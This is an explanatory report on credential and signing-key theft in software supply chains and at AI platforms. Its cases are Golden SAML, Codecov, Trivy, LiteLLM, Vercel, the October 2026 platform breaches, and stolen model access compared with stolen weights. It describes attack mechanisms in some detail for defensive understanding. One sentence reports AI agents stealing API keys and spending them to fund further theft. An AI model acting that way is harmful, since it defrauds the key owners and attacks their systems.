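Organisations that run their own identity provider often connect it to outside cloud services through Security Assertion Markup Language (SAML), a standard for signed messages that do the same job as the tokens described earlier.

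Suppose Maria's shipping firm runs an identity provider on a server at its head office. The firm rents its mail, travel booking and timesheet systems from three cloud companies. Each company accepts tokens signed by the firm and trusts that the firm's server has checked who Maria is.

The firm also uses Orion, which administrators commonly give wide privileges because it has to monitor and manage equipment across the network. An intruder who takes over the Orion server can use those privileges to gain more, and may eventually control the firm's sign-in server. Organisations typically store the private signing key on that server, where anyone with administrative rights can access it. With a copy of the key, the intruder can forge a token in the name of Maria or her chief executive, and all three cloud companies will accept it.

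The technique is known as Golden SAML. CyberArk, the security company where Reiner worked, described it in 2017, and Reiner calls the SolarWinds campaign its first documented use in a real attack. The intruders needed the private signing key, although accounts of the campaign usually refer to the theft of a "token-signing certificate", which contains only the matching public key.

In the Golden SAML attacks, unlike the 2023 attack on Microsoft's mail system, the cloud services received tokens signed with the right key for the right organisation, so there was no reason to reject them. The technique does not depend on a software flaw, and NSA stressed that it reveals no weakness in the design of SAML or of the cloud services.

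The intruders could also forge sign-ins without stealing a key. A cloud service keeps settings that specify whose signatures it accepts for each customer, and Microsoft saw the intruders change these settings so that the service also accepted tokens signed with their own certificate. They could then sign tokens on their own computers. CISA warned that such sign-ins might take place entirely outside the organisation's known systems, where its staff might not see them. Replacing the organisation's original key would not end this access, because the forged tokens are signed with a different one.

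The intruders also added new credentials to applications that already had permission to read mail, such as mail archiving tools, so their access looked like the application's normal activity. They often read the mailboxes of IT and security staff, including incident responders. This meant they could read an organisation's emails about its own investigation, so CISA told victims to use separate channels.

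A forged token bypasses the code from Maria's phone only if the firm's identity provider is the system that asks for it. If the cloud service itself asks for the code after accepting the token, the intruder still needs her phone. Reiner notes that organisations often adopt shared sign-in for convenience, and a second prompt at every service would reduce that convenience.

Reiner adds that organisations almost never change their token-signing certificates, so a stolen key may remain useful for a long time. Changing one means re-establishing trust with every service that relies on it. In the example, the firm and all three of its cloud companies would have to switch to the new certificate.

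A firm's signing key works on any system configured to trust it, which may include systems on the firm's own premises and cloud services from any supplier, but it does not work at another firm. The tampered update gave the intruders a way into thousands of networks, but they had to steal a key or add a certificate at each organisation where they wanted to forge sign-ins. In 2023, Storm-0558 could use a single Microsoft key to forge tokens for many organisations without entering any of their networks.

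Disconnecting the Orion server did not necessarily shut out an intruder who already had a signing key or credentials attached to a mail application, because neither depends on that server. CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion systems on 13 December 2020. Eleven days later, the Justice Department learned of previously unknown malicious activity involving its Microsoft 365 email, according to its *Department of Justice Statement on Solarwinds Update*.

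### Victims entered by other routes

Some of the campaign's victims did not use Orion. CISA found that the intruders had entered some networks by guessing passwords, by spraying (trying a few likely passwords against many accounts), or by using poorly protected administrator credentials that worked from outside the network. CISA also investigated organisations that had Orion but saw no sign that anyone had exploited it there.

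The roughly 100 companies and nine agencies in the White House's count should therefore not all be attributed to the update. CISA gives no breakdown by route, and Microsoft could not always determine how the intruders had obtained a victim's signing key. Forged tokens do not prove that the intruders entered through Orion. On 7 December 2020, before the SolarWinds compromise became public, NSA reported that intruders were using a previously unknown flaw in VMware's sign-in products to forge the same kind of token.

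Researchers saw the intruders use Orion against one think tank in June and July 2020, but only on their third attempt to get in, according to Nextgov's *CISA* (2020). The security company Volexity also caught the group using a different stolen secret, a key connected with Duo, which adds a second check when users sign in to their mail. The group used the key to generate a cookie that let it skip that check.

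## Codecov, Trivy and LiteLLM: credentials taken from build pipelines

The SolarWinds intruders altered a large product that customers installed and kept for months, but an intruder who only wants credentials can tamper with something as small as a script that runs for a few seconds inside each customer's build pipeline. In 2021 an intruder did this to a script from Codecov, whose service measures how much of a program its tests exercise. In 2026 intruders tampered with Trivy, a scanner that checks software for known flaws, and used credentials the tampered scanner collected to alter LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to many AI models.

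### Secrets in environment variables

Suppose Maria's shipping firm writes its own parcel-tracking app. Each time a programmer changes the code, the firm's pipeline starts a job on a machine called a runner. The runner downloads the code, tests it, sends a coverage report to Codecov, and then signs and publishes the app. Several of these steps need a credential. The firm's engineers keep the credentials in the pipeline's settings, because every programmer could read them in the source code. When a job starts, the pipeline passes them to the runner as environment variables, which are named values that running programs can read.

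| Variable (invented) | Step that needs it | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| COVERAGE_TOKEN | Sending the coverage report | Send false reports |
| SIGNING_KEY | Signing the app | Sign a tampered app in the firm's name |
| PUBLISH_TOKEN | Publishing the app | Replace the app that customers download |
| CLOUD_KEY | Updating the firm's servers | Enter the firm's cloud account |

A program normally inherits all the environment variables of the program that started it. If a build keeps four secrets in these variables, the coverage script receives all four, although it needs only one, unless the engineers separate the steps. A tampered script can copy them with a standard command that prints every variable. If 1,000 firms ran the script and each kept four secrets this way, one altered file would yield 4,000 secrets, 3,000 of them unrelated to code coverage.

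### Codecov's upload script

Codecov's customers sent in their reports with a script called the Bash Uploader. Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the compromise to a key that the company had published by accident:

1. Codecov offered a version of its service that customers could run on their own machines. It distributed this version as a public Docker image, a bundle that contains a program and everything the program needs to run. Developers assemble an image in layers, each of which records the changes made at one stage. If one stage adds a file and a later one deletes it, the file disappears from the finished system but stays in the earlier layer. An intermediate layer of Codecov's image held a key to the company's storage on Google's cloud, and the intruder extracted it.
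2. Customers downloaded the Bash Uploader directly from that storage. The intruder used the key to alter the stored copy.
3. When a customer's pipeline ran the altered script, the script sent the address of the customer's code repository and the pipeline's environment variables to an outside server.

Codecov's ready-made components for three popular build services relied on the same script, so their users were exposed too. With permission to change one stored file, the intruder could run code inside the pipelines of Codecov's customers without entering the systems where Codecov wrote its software.

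Many pipelines used a single command to download the script and immediately run it. Customers always got the latest version this way, but they had no chance to inspect it first. The intruder had access from 31 January to 1 April 2021, and a customer lost secrets only if its pipeline downloaded and ran the script while the altered version was in place.

A firm lost its secrets only if its pipeline ran while the altered script was in storage. If the script was there from 14:00 to 16:00, for example, a run at 15:00 would have exposed the firm's secrets, but runs at 13:00 and 17:00 would not. A firm whose programmers changed the code fifty times a day was therefore far more likely to lose its secrets than one that released an update each month. A single run was enough, because a pipeline usually receives the same secrets every time.

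Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) notified affected customers on 15 April, and they then had to work out what they had lost. Codecov advised them to print the variables in every pipeline step that had run the script and consider what a stranger could do with each one. This could miss a secret if a customer had changed its settings since the theft. From 29 April, Codecov's application also listed the names of variables that might have leaked.

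### From Codecov to HashiCorp's signing key

HashiCorp makes Terraform, a tool companies use to set up cloud servers from written instructions. A few of HashiCorp's pipelines ran the altered script, and their environment variables included the private key HashiCorp used to sign its releases.

HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021) explains that the company used the key to sign a list of file hashes published with each release. A customer who downloaded Terraform could check the signature on the list and compare the file's hash with the one listed. A thief with the key could tamper with Terraform and sign a new list containing the altered file's hash, and the customer's check would pass. The thief would still have to get the tampered file to the customer, for example by breaking into HashiCorp's download site. HashiCorp told customers to download its products only from official sources.

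The exposed key could not forge the separate signatures that HashiCorp used for its Mac and Windows releases and for its Linux packages.

HashiCorp began its response on 15 April, the day Codecov disclosed its breach. By 22 April it had created a new key, revoked the old one and re-signed most of its existing releases. Terraform also had to be updated, because it automatically downloads add-ons that connect it to particular cloud services and checks their signatures itself. On 26 April HashiCorp released versions of Terraform that used the new key. Until customers installed one, their copies presumably still relied on the exposed key.

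HashiCorp found no evidence that anyone had misused the key. It examined logs, signatures and storage records, and compared its releases with copies it knew to be good. This is good evidence that nobody replaced the files on HashiCorp's own site, but weaker evidence that no thief sent a forged release to a single target by another route. It is also unclear whether the thieves noticed the key among the secrets they had collected.

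Still, a storage key left in one company's Docker image had exposed a signing key that another company's customers relied on. A firm that used Terraform could have been at risk even if it had never heard of Codecov.

HashiCorp had to replace signing keys again less than two years later, when the build service CircleCI warned customers of a security incident. HashiCorp's *HCSEC-2023-01* (2023) says the company decided to rotate every secret stored in CircleCI or connected to it, including the key for its Linux packages, whose signing had been unaffected in 2021. HashiCorp again found no sign of unauthorised access to its own systems.

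### The order of events in 2026

Press accounts differ on when the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises began. 24tv.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, dates the attack on Trivy to 24 March, the day the tampered LiteLLM appeared. A Russian report, Xakep's *Компрометация LiteLLM привела к утечке терабайтов учетных данных* (2026), starts in early March with an add-on that connects Trivy to a code editor. The maintainers' dates are more reliable because the maintainers had direct access to the records. The table takes its dates from *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) by Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, and from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

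| Date in 2026 (times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Intruders exploit a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated systems on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, and take a privileged access token |
| 1 March | Aqua discloses the incident and replaces credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March, about 17:43 | Intruders use the remaining access to tamper with two Trivy components, and soon afterwards release a tampered version of the scanner |
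| 19 March, about 20:38 | Aqua identifies the attack and removes tampered files |
| 22 March | Intruders publish two more tampered versions and make internal Aqua repositories public |
| 24 March, 10:39 | A tampered version of LiteLLM appears, and a second follows soon afterwards |

Aqua says it contained the attack of 19 March at about 20:38, but according to its list of exposure times, customers could still get the tampered scanner for another hour and one of the components until 05:40 the next morning.

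The malware contained the name of TeamPCP, a criminal group known for attacks on cloud systems. Aqua says the name could have been planted to mislead investigators, but considers the attribution plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools.

### How Trivy collected secrets

A typical pipeline refers to a component on GitHub by a tag, such as a version number. A tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and someone with enough access can point it elsewhere. The intruders redirected 76 of the 77 tags on one Trivy component (75 according to another passage in Aqua's account). Companies that had used the same old version for years then ran new code without changing anything in their pipelines.

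The intruders copied the original authors' names, dates and descriptions onto their altered code. They could not copy the signatures that GitHub had added to the originals, so the replacements were unsigned. Some replacements were dated 2021 but built on code from March 2026. Anyone who examined them closely could have spotted the forgery, but pipelines don't usually make such checks. A pipeline that referred to the code by its full hash would have kept running the old version, because changing the code changes the hash.

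The altered component ran a 204-line script. The first half stole credentials and the second half performed the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. The theft had three stages:

1. The script read environment variables from the runner's programs. On runners that GitHub operated, it also searched the memory of the program in charge of the job, where GitHub keeps the job's secrets. On companies' own runners, it looked through more than 50 locations where credentials are often stored, including cloud keys, database passwords and cryptocurrency wallets.
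2. It encrypted what it found so that only the intruders could read it.
3. It sent the result to a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters. If that failed and it had a suitable token, it created a public repository in the victim's own GitHub account and left the encrypted file there for the intruders to collect.

Codecov's altered script took only environment variables and a repository address. The Trivy malware also searched the runner's memory and files, so it could steal secrets that a company had kept out of environment variables.

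Aqua found no sign that its commercial products were affected. It builds them separately from the open-source Trivy project, with different credentials, pipelines and signing systems.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM gives programmers one way to send requests to AI models from many providers. Companies that run it as a gateway often store their providers' API keys in it. These credentials identify a paying customer's software, so anyone who controls the gateway can use every provider account connected to it. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet, 294 of which accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234".

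Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, explain how the intruders got from Trivy to LiteLLM. They are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, and they name three causes:

- All the steps in LiteLLM's pipeline ran in one shared environment, so a security scanner could read credentials meant for publishing.
- The publishing credentials were long-lived secrets in environment variables.
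- The pipeline did not specify which version of Trivy to install, so it accepted the tampered one.

Any one of three changes would probably have prevented the theft or made the stolen credentials useless. Pinning Trivy to an older version would have avoided the malware. Running the scanner in its own environment would have left it no publishing credentials to steal, and short-lived credentials might have expired before the intruders could use them.

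The intruders took the publishing credentials and uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository where Python programmers download packages. They bypassed LiteLLM's pipeline, and the source code on GitHub contained no malicious code. They had used a stolen release credential to reach a second company's customers, whereas HashiCorp had found no sign that anyone used its exposed signing key.

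The two tampered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, were available for about 40 minutes. They searched for the same kinds of secrets as the Trivy malware and sent them to an address that resembled LiteLLM's. FutureSearch, which first reported the tampering to PyPI, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the malware also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of servers that run programs together.

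As with Codecov, exposure depended on timing, but also on a pipeline's settings. Pipelines set to install the newest LiteLLM during the window received the malware, but those set to install version 1.82.6 did not. Some companies received it without choosing to install LiteLLM, because another package they used depended on it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image were safe because the company built that image from fixed versions of its components.

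### What the figure of 434,000 counts

Hudson Rock and CloudSEK, two security companies, published estimates of the damage in August 2026. Hudson Rock had obtained a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data, which held 433,909 files according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). It linked 118,829 of the records copied from runners to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK (2026) said that more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 pipelines were potentially affected.

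The two larger numbers are probably counts of the same thing, because they are so close. If so, Hudson Rock's description of them as files is more accurate than CloudSEK's as pipelines. One pipeline can produce many files, because it may run several times and the malware may collect secrets more than once in each run. Version 1.82.8 made repeated collection more likely, because it included a file that Python runs every time it starts.

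A later incident also suggests that 434,000 is too high to be a count of separate pipelines. In October 2026, another tampered LiteLLM release was on PyPI for about 100 minutes and drew roughly 49,000 downloads. At that rate, 40 minutes would bring about 20,000. The comparison is rough, because demand may have differed in March and a company can use one downloaded copy in many pipelines, but these factors would have to explain a roughly twentyfold gap.

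CloudSEK stresses that its figures measure exposure, and that an organisation in its dataset has not necessarily been breached or lost data. Xakep nevertheless reported as fact that the attackers stole secrets from 434,000 pipelines.

The archive is better evidence of theft, because security researcher Kevin Beaumont confirmed with several victims that the data was genuine. The thieves had therefore copied secrets from those organisations, and some of the credentials reportedly still worked months later. Neither company's total measures how many organisations intruders later entered with the stolen secrets.

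The number of affected organisations is also uncertain, because a file may not show whose secrets it contains. Hudson Rock found one file with an email address from the broadcaster SiriusXM, but server names in it pointed to SiriusXM's subsidiary AdsWizz. Many other files contained passwords and cloud keys but no company name. The true number of organisations could therefore be higher than 2,500, even if the number of pipelines is well below 434,000.

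### A second LiteLLM compromise in October 2026

IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that the company tightened its release process after the March incident by moving releases to a private repository, signing its Docker images and allowing only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. The company also adopted a PyPI feature that removes the need for a stored publishing password. Even so, on 21 October an attacker made LiteLLM's own pipeline build, sign and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

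The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises LiteLLM's analysis of what went wrong:

1. On 27 May, a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform went into a public repository. The team noticed and marked the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. On 10 October, the attacker used the key to enter the platform and copied a GitHub token. The platform needed the token only to propose changes to code. But the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so it gave full access to every repository.
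3. The attacker used that access to run jobs that leaked more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the malicious release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

Early reports gave a different explanation. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that the company first suspected the attacker had found the tokens in an internal gateway's logs. LiteLLM (2026) later warned that some of its early statements were wrong or incomplete, and directed readers to the analysis it published on 23 October.

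The pipeline took its code from a repository named Berri-AI (the company's real name is BerriAI) and signed the result as usual. Like SolarWinds' customers, LiteLLM's users received a tampered product with a genuine signature. Removing the publishing password from the pipeline did not help, because the attacker did not need to steal it.

The October release also reached people who had not been affected in March. LiteLLM's public Docker images, including those tagged "latest", carried the malware for more than two and a half hours. Many users download the "latest" images automatically. Enterprise customers who used the company's private registry were not affected.

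### What AI companies lost

LiteLLM is the clearest example of an AI company that confirmed a theft of its credentials. In March, the intruders took its credentials for publishing to PyPI and two Docker image registries. In October, the attacker took GitHub tokens belonging to the organisation's owner and two engineers. Both thefts gave the intruders a way to reach LiteLLM's users.

In a separate campaign in May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the Python package of Mistral AI, a French company that develops models. LiteLLM's notice about the incident does not say what, if anything, they took from Mistral. CloudSEK's dataset includes Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI models run on, but CloudSEK cautions that a listing is a reason to investigate and does not confirm a theft.

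The malware in these cases looked for credentials, and model weights were not among its stated targets. A stolen API key lets a thief send requests to a model at the owner's expense, but not copy its weights. A thief with a stolen cloud key can download the weights if the company keeps them in the account the key opens and the key has permission to read them.

The attacker began testing stolen Amazon cloud keys within about four and a half hours of the October release, to see which AI models each key gave access to. Wiz linked the testing to a known crime in which thieves run AI services on their victims' accounts.

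## Customer credentials held by cloud and AI platforms

The altered scripts in the pipeline attacks could copy a customer's secrets only while running in that customer's pipeline. A hosting platform runs its customers' applications and may keep their secrets for years, so an intruder there doesn't have to wait for anyone to start a build.

Suppose Maria's shipping firm moves its parcel-tracking app to such a platform. The app looks up parcels in a database, sends messages through a mail service and uses an AI model to answer questions. Each service requires a key. The firm enters the three keys in the platform's settings, and the platform passes them to the app as environment variables whenever the app starts.

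Cloud and AI platforms often store keys that a customer's app uses to access other services, such as a mail service. The app has to present the actual key, so the platform must be able to recover it and can't store only a hash, as a website can for a password it only has to check. The platform can encrypt the key on disk, but some part of its software has to decrypt it, and the same software typically does this for every customer. An intruder who controls that software can read the keys of unrelated customers.

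Other platforms hold OAuth tokens, which a user grants by clicking "Allow" when an app asks to read a calendar or mailbox. A thief can use these tokens, like other bearer tokens, without the user's password or the code from the user's phone, according to Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025). Ted Shorter of the security company Keyfactor told IT Brew that the long-lived keys that connect online services are effectively "fixed passwords".

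### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Salesloft sells software for sales teams. Its customers could connect Drift, an AI chat agent for sales enquiries, to their accounts at Salesforce, an online service for keeping customer records. Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections.

Intruders broke into Salesloft and stole the tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025). From 8 August 2025 until at least 18 August, they used the tokens to enter customers' Salesforce accounts and export large volumes of data. Google Threat Intelligence Group tracks the intruders as UNC6395.

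Austin Larsen, an analyst at Google, told CyberScoop that the company knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. That figure is for exposure, so fewer may have lost data.

The intruders searched the exported sales records for credentials, which Google considered their main aim, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Rapid7 lists Amazon cloud keys, passwords and tokens for the data service Snowflake among the stolen material. People presumably paste such secrets into messages and notes that end up in sales records. Intruders could therefore steal the key to a company's cloud servers through a chat agent that had no connection to those servers.

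The tokens also gave the intruders access outside Salesforce. On 9 August they used tokens from Drift's email feature to read a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Wiz advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications. An intruder reached its customers' secrets through an unrelated company, in steps that Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* sets out from both companies' statements:

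1. In March 2026 the intruder entered the Amazon cloud account of Context.ai, which makes AI office software, and probably copied OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users.
2. One of those users was a Vercel employee who had signed up with a work account and granted the software "Allow All" permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer of Context.ai.
3. The intruder used the employee's token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace and took over the employee's account.
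4. From that account the intruder got into some of Vercel's internal environments and read customers' environment variables.

Vercel encrypted all of these variables on its disks. It also let customers mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading the value back. The intruder read variables that customers had left unmarked, so a customer's exposure could depend on this one setting.

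Vercel confirmed that the intruder had compromised the credentials of a "limited subset of customers". Someone using the name ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered the stolen data for sale and claimed that it could support the largest supply-chain attack ever. The group denied involvement, although IT Brew names it as the culprit. Vercel checked its widely used open-source projects and concluded that they were safe, so the seller's claim about a supply-chain attack has little support.

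The theft of Context.ai's tokens may have exposed hundreds of other users at many organisations. Vercel was one victim of this theft from a credential store before the intruder reached the secrets Vercel held for its own customers.

### Nvidia Brev, October 2026

Brev, a platform owned by Nvidia, gives developers access to cloud machines and sets up an SSH key for them. SSH is a standard way to log in to a remote computer and run commands on it, and whoever holds the private key can log in.

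Nvidia found unauthorised activity on its Brev platform between 4 and 20 October 2026. It told affected customers that the intruders might have obtained information stored on the platform, including SSH keys. Nvidia replaced the keys and said it had found no evidence of misuse. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports that Nvidia did not explain how the intruders got in or disclose whether they had accessed customers' data or workloads. The article does not say how many customers were affected, and Nvidia has not confirmed that anyone took a key.

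An SSH key can be more dangerous than the keys in Maria's app because it may give control of a whole machine. If a customer kept model weights on that machine, a thief who could reach it over the network and had enough rights could copy them like any other file.

### The October incidents at AI platforms

Brev was one of many platforms affected that month. On 30 October, Read and McCarthy (2026) of Wiz, in *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms*, counted nine that had disclosed incidents since the start of the month. Wiz later added five more, including Brev. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) puts the total at 14, plus an unconfirmed report about the platform RunPod. That list may be incomplete, since it omits WorkOS, whose disclosure appears in the headline of Arghire (2026), *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev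 Disclose Hacks*.

The intruders got in by different routes. Fireworks AI, Zeabur and Lightning AI blamed stolen credentials. Railway suspected that someone had gained extra privileges in its build systems. Warp pointed to a supplier, and OpenCode to an old system of its own. Wiz found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all the intrusions. In all the public reports, the intruders targeted stored environment variables, especially those containing keys to AI models.

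Encrypting the variables gave customers limited reassurance. KIberblick's *Northflank* (2026) reports that Northflank told its customers to assume the intruders had decrypted all of them, and that the warning covered every kind of secret the platform stored. UA.News' *Railway urges users to rotate secret keys after cyberattack* reports that Railway said intruders might have obtained encrypted variables and, in some cases, their decrypted contents. Both warnings were precautions issued during an investigation, so neither shows how many secrets the intruders read.

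Customers of another company, the data-processing platform Qubole, had data stolen that month without sharing any secrets. They had set their Amazon cloud accounts to trust Qubole's accounts. Intruders took over two of Qubole's accounts and used them to enter dozens of companies' environments between 14 and 26 October, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii*. Some customers had stopped using the connection but had never removed Qubole's access.

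The intruders listed the files in each customer's storage and downloaded whatever the connection allowed, including millions of files from one customer. Thieves who work this way would take any model weights stored there, even if they weren't looking for them.

### Using a model and copying it

Most of the AI keys that the October intruders sought let the holder use a model. Amazon Bedrock, for example, runs models from several companies on Amazon's servers. When a customer's program sends a request with a key, Bedrock computes an answer from the weights, which stay on those servers, and Amazon bills the key's owner.

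Read and McCarthy followed two companies' Bedrock keys after one of the October breaches. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, someone using what looked like a home internet connection tested both keys, along with keys from other organisations. For the next several days, the keys received only 14 to 120 requests a day. The requests on the two keys arrived about a minute apart, which suggests that a single program was checking that both still worked.

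Four days after the test, somebody began using one stolen key heavily, sending about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. About 90% succeeded, and three quarters of the successful requests went to Anthropic's Opus models. The key's settings let Bedrock spread requests across regions, so only about 6% hit Amazon's rate limits.

The other key, which had tighter restrictions, turned up seven days after the test in what Wiz took to be a pool of keys that someone was reselling access to. One IP address sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded, according to Infobae. At list prices, use of the two keys came to more than $100,000.

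In neither case did the thief get the weights. Every answer was the output of a model that remained on Amazon's servers, and a million answers don't add up to a copy of the numbers that produced them. Stealing access and stealing weights differ in several ways:

| | Stolen access key | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| What the thief has | Answers to requests | A copy of the model |
| Where the model runs | On the provider's servers | On any suitable chips the thief can get |
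| Who pays to run it | The key's owner | The thief |
| What the provider can do | See, limit or refuse requests | Nothing on the thief's own machines |
| After the owner cancels the key | Access ends, but the thief keeps the answers | The copy still works |

A stolen API key may be more useful than stolen model weights to a thief who wants to resell cheap answers, because the key comes with the use of someone else's chips. Amazon described a campaign in which AI agents spent about a month stealing API keys from exposed applications. The agents used the stolen keys to pay for the AI models they needed to find more keys, according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*.

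Someone with access to a model can still copy some of the abilities that make it valuable without obtaining its weights. OpenCode and CommandCode blamed their incidents on attempts at distillation, in which someone trains a new model, with different weights, on the answers of a better one. Infobae notes that Wiz does not claim to know who was behind the incidents, so distillation remains the two companies' explanation.

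Access to a private model can also expose what its owner wanted to keep secret. In 2025, an employee of Elon Musk's company xAI left a key in a public code repository, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025). For about two months, anyone who found the key could have used it to query at least 60 private models. Some were unreleased, and some had apparently been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. The article describes permission to query the models, not to download their weights.

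### Fireworks AI and its customers' weights

Fireworks AI runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, for other businesses. It had two breaches in October and is the clearest case from that month in which intruders reached weights.

An intruder used internal credentials to read environment variables in a limited number of Fireworks customer accounts. Fireworks detected this on 6 October and reported no evidence of access to models, training data or customers' requests in its initial bulletin.

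The other breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day the intruders used that access to enter Fireworks' development systems and start an unauthorised program, which led to a further leak of customer data. Inc. Russia reports that in a statement on 9 November, Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the compromised material. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers' personal information* says that Fireworks' updated bulletin listed certain customers' weights among the compromised material.

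Accounts differ on which breach exposed the weights. Inc. Russia links them to the later breach. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says investigators found "partially created" models among the material exposed in the first breach. If UNN is right, the initial bulletin's assurance about models was mistaken.

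Fireworks also revised what it told Notion, a maker of note and document software. On 2 November it told customers about unauthorised access, which the developers at first thought involved only synthetic test data. Four days later it warned that real records might have leaked, and on 8 November the parties confirmed that the intruders had obtained transcripts of Notion users' AI chats. The dates come from UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. A company that says early on that it has found no evidence of access to model weights may simply not have finished looking.

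The affected weights were probably versions of open models that customers had trained further on their own data, since a thief could download the originals for free. These versions can be valuable to the businesses that made them. "Compromised" could mean that the intruders copied complete sets of weights or only that they had access to them. In its statement of 9 November, Fireworks described a break-in to research and development machines, so the case doesn't show that the intruders entered the servers that answer customers' requests.

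Fireworks believed that the intruders wanted money and may have planned to resell access to AI models, according to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers' chats*. If so, they exposed weights while trying to steal access. The intruders also reached Cursor, which makes a programming tool. Cursor said on 13 November that the attack had started with an access key it had given Fireworks. The intruders then used credentials found in the exposed data to publish a malicious extension for Cursor's users.

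### Which other platforms exposed models or servers

For most of the other platforms, the public evidence is about credentials, and the risk to weights depends on what those credentials could open. OpenCode's console stored customers' keys for outside AI companies, and users reported unauthorised charges from hundreds of dollars to more than $1,000, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). The keys could be used with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The charges are evidence of stolen access, but they don't show whether those companies' weights were exposed.

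| Platform | What intruders reached or may have reached | What this meant for models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | API keys and other secrets of more than 1% of customers | Thieves used other companies' models at customers' expense |
| Northflank | Customers' environment variables | Customers reported unauthorised use of their AI keys |
| Railway | Customers' environment variables, some of them decrypted | Any access to weights would depend on each stored key's permissions |
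| Nvidia Brev | SSH keys to customers' machines | A thief might have copied weights kept on those machines, but Nvidia found no misuse |

Lightning AI said the intruders used stolen credentials, but that doesn't establish whether they could reach weights or the servers running models. Most of the companies were still investigating when Read and McCarthy wrote, and few had published technical details.

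In work presented in 2024, a team from Wiz uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, three services that store or run models. The team broke out of the software containers that separated customers from one another and gained access to other customers' private models and datasets. The researchers did not need to steal a customer's credentials, so customers who protected their own keys would still have been exposed. According to TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024), the three companies fixed the flaws.

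NEAR AI runs models for customers with SGLang, an open-source program that loads a model and computes its answers. In November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on a server that was answering users' requests, and from there reached an older internal system. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker downloaded account details of about 100 users and gained access to 18 AI agents, including their chat histories. Logs also exposed two customers' API keys.

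The Block does not list model weights among the stolen material. But such a server keeps them in memory, so an attacker who can run code there may be able to read them, depending on the code's privileges. On 8 November the attacker could have watched users' requests as the server processed them. This included requests in a confidential mode designed to hide them even from the machine's operator, because the attacker's code was running inside the protected environment. The attacker entered only one server, but NEAR AI had to patch SGLang on all its servers.

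## Who noticed the intrusions and what revoking the secrets achieved

Customers noticed the intrusions of 2020, 2021 and 2023 before the companies that made the software or owned the key did. FireEye, a security company that used SolarWinds' Orion software, found the backdoor in it in 2020 while investigating a break-in on its own network. A Codecov customer caught the 2021 intrusion, and a Microsoft customer caught the 2023 one. The intrusions of March 2026 were detected much faster.

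| Case | Time undetected | Who noticed, and the signal | Time from detection to revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds update, 2020 | About eight months after customers could first download it | FireEye, after an alert about a second phone on an employee's account | About three months for the signing certificate |
| Codecov script, 2021 | Two months | A customer, whose hash of the script did not match the published one | Codecov ended the intruder's access the same day, but told affected customers two weeks later |
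| Microsoft key, 2023 | A month from the first known use, and possibly more than two years from the theft | The State Department, from unusual access to mailboxes | Nine days, or at least eleven (the dates conflict) |
| Trivy, March 2026 | About three hours | Aqua, which maintains Trivy | Tampered files gone by the next morning, but some credentials stolen that month reportedly still worked in August |
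| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 40 minutes at most | FutureSearch, which reported it to PyPI | Tampered versions gone within 40 minutes, with the same doubt about stolen credentials |

When theft is automatic, the time an intrusion goes undetected is a poor measure of the damage. Storm-0558 chose whose mail to read and entered 22 organisations in several weeks. The Trivy and LiteLLM malware instead copied whatever secrets it found the first time it ran, so a company could lose all the secrets in its pipeline long before anyone noticed.

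### A paid log and a custom rule

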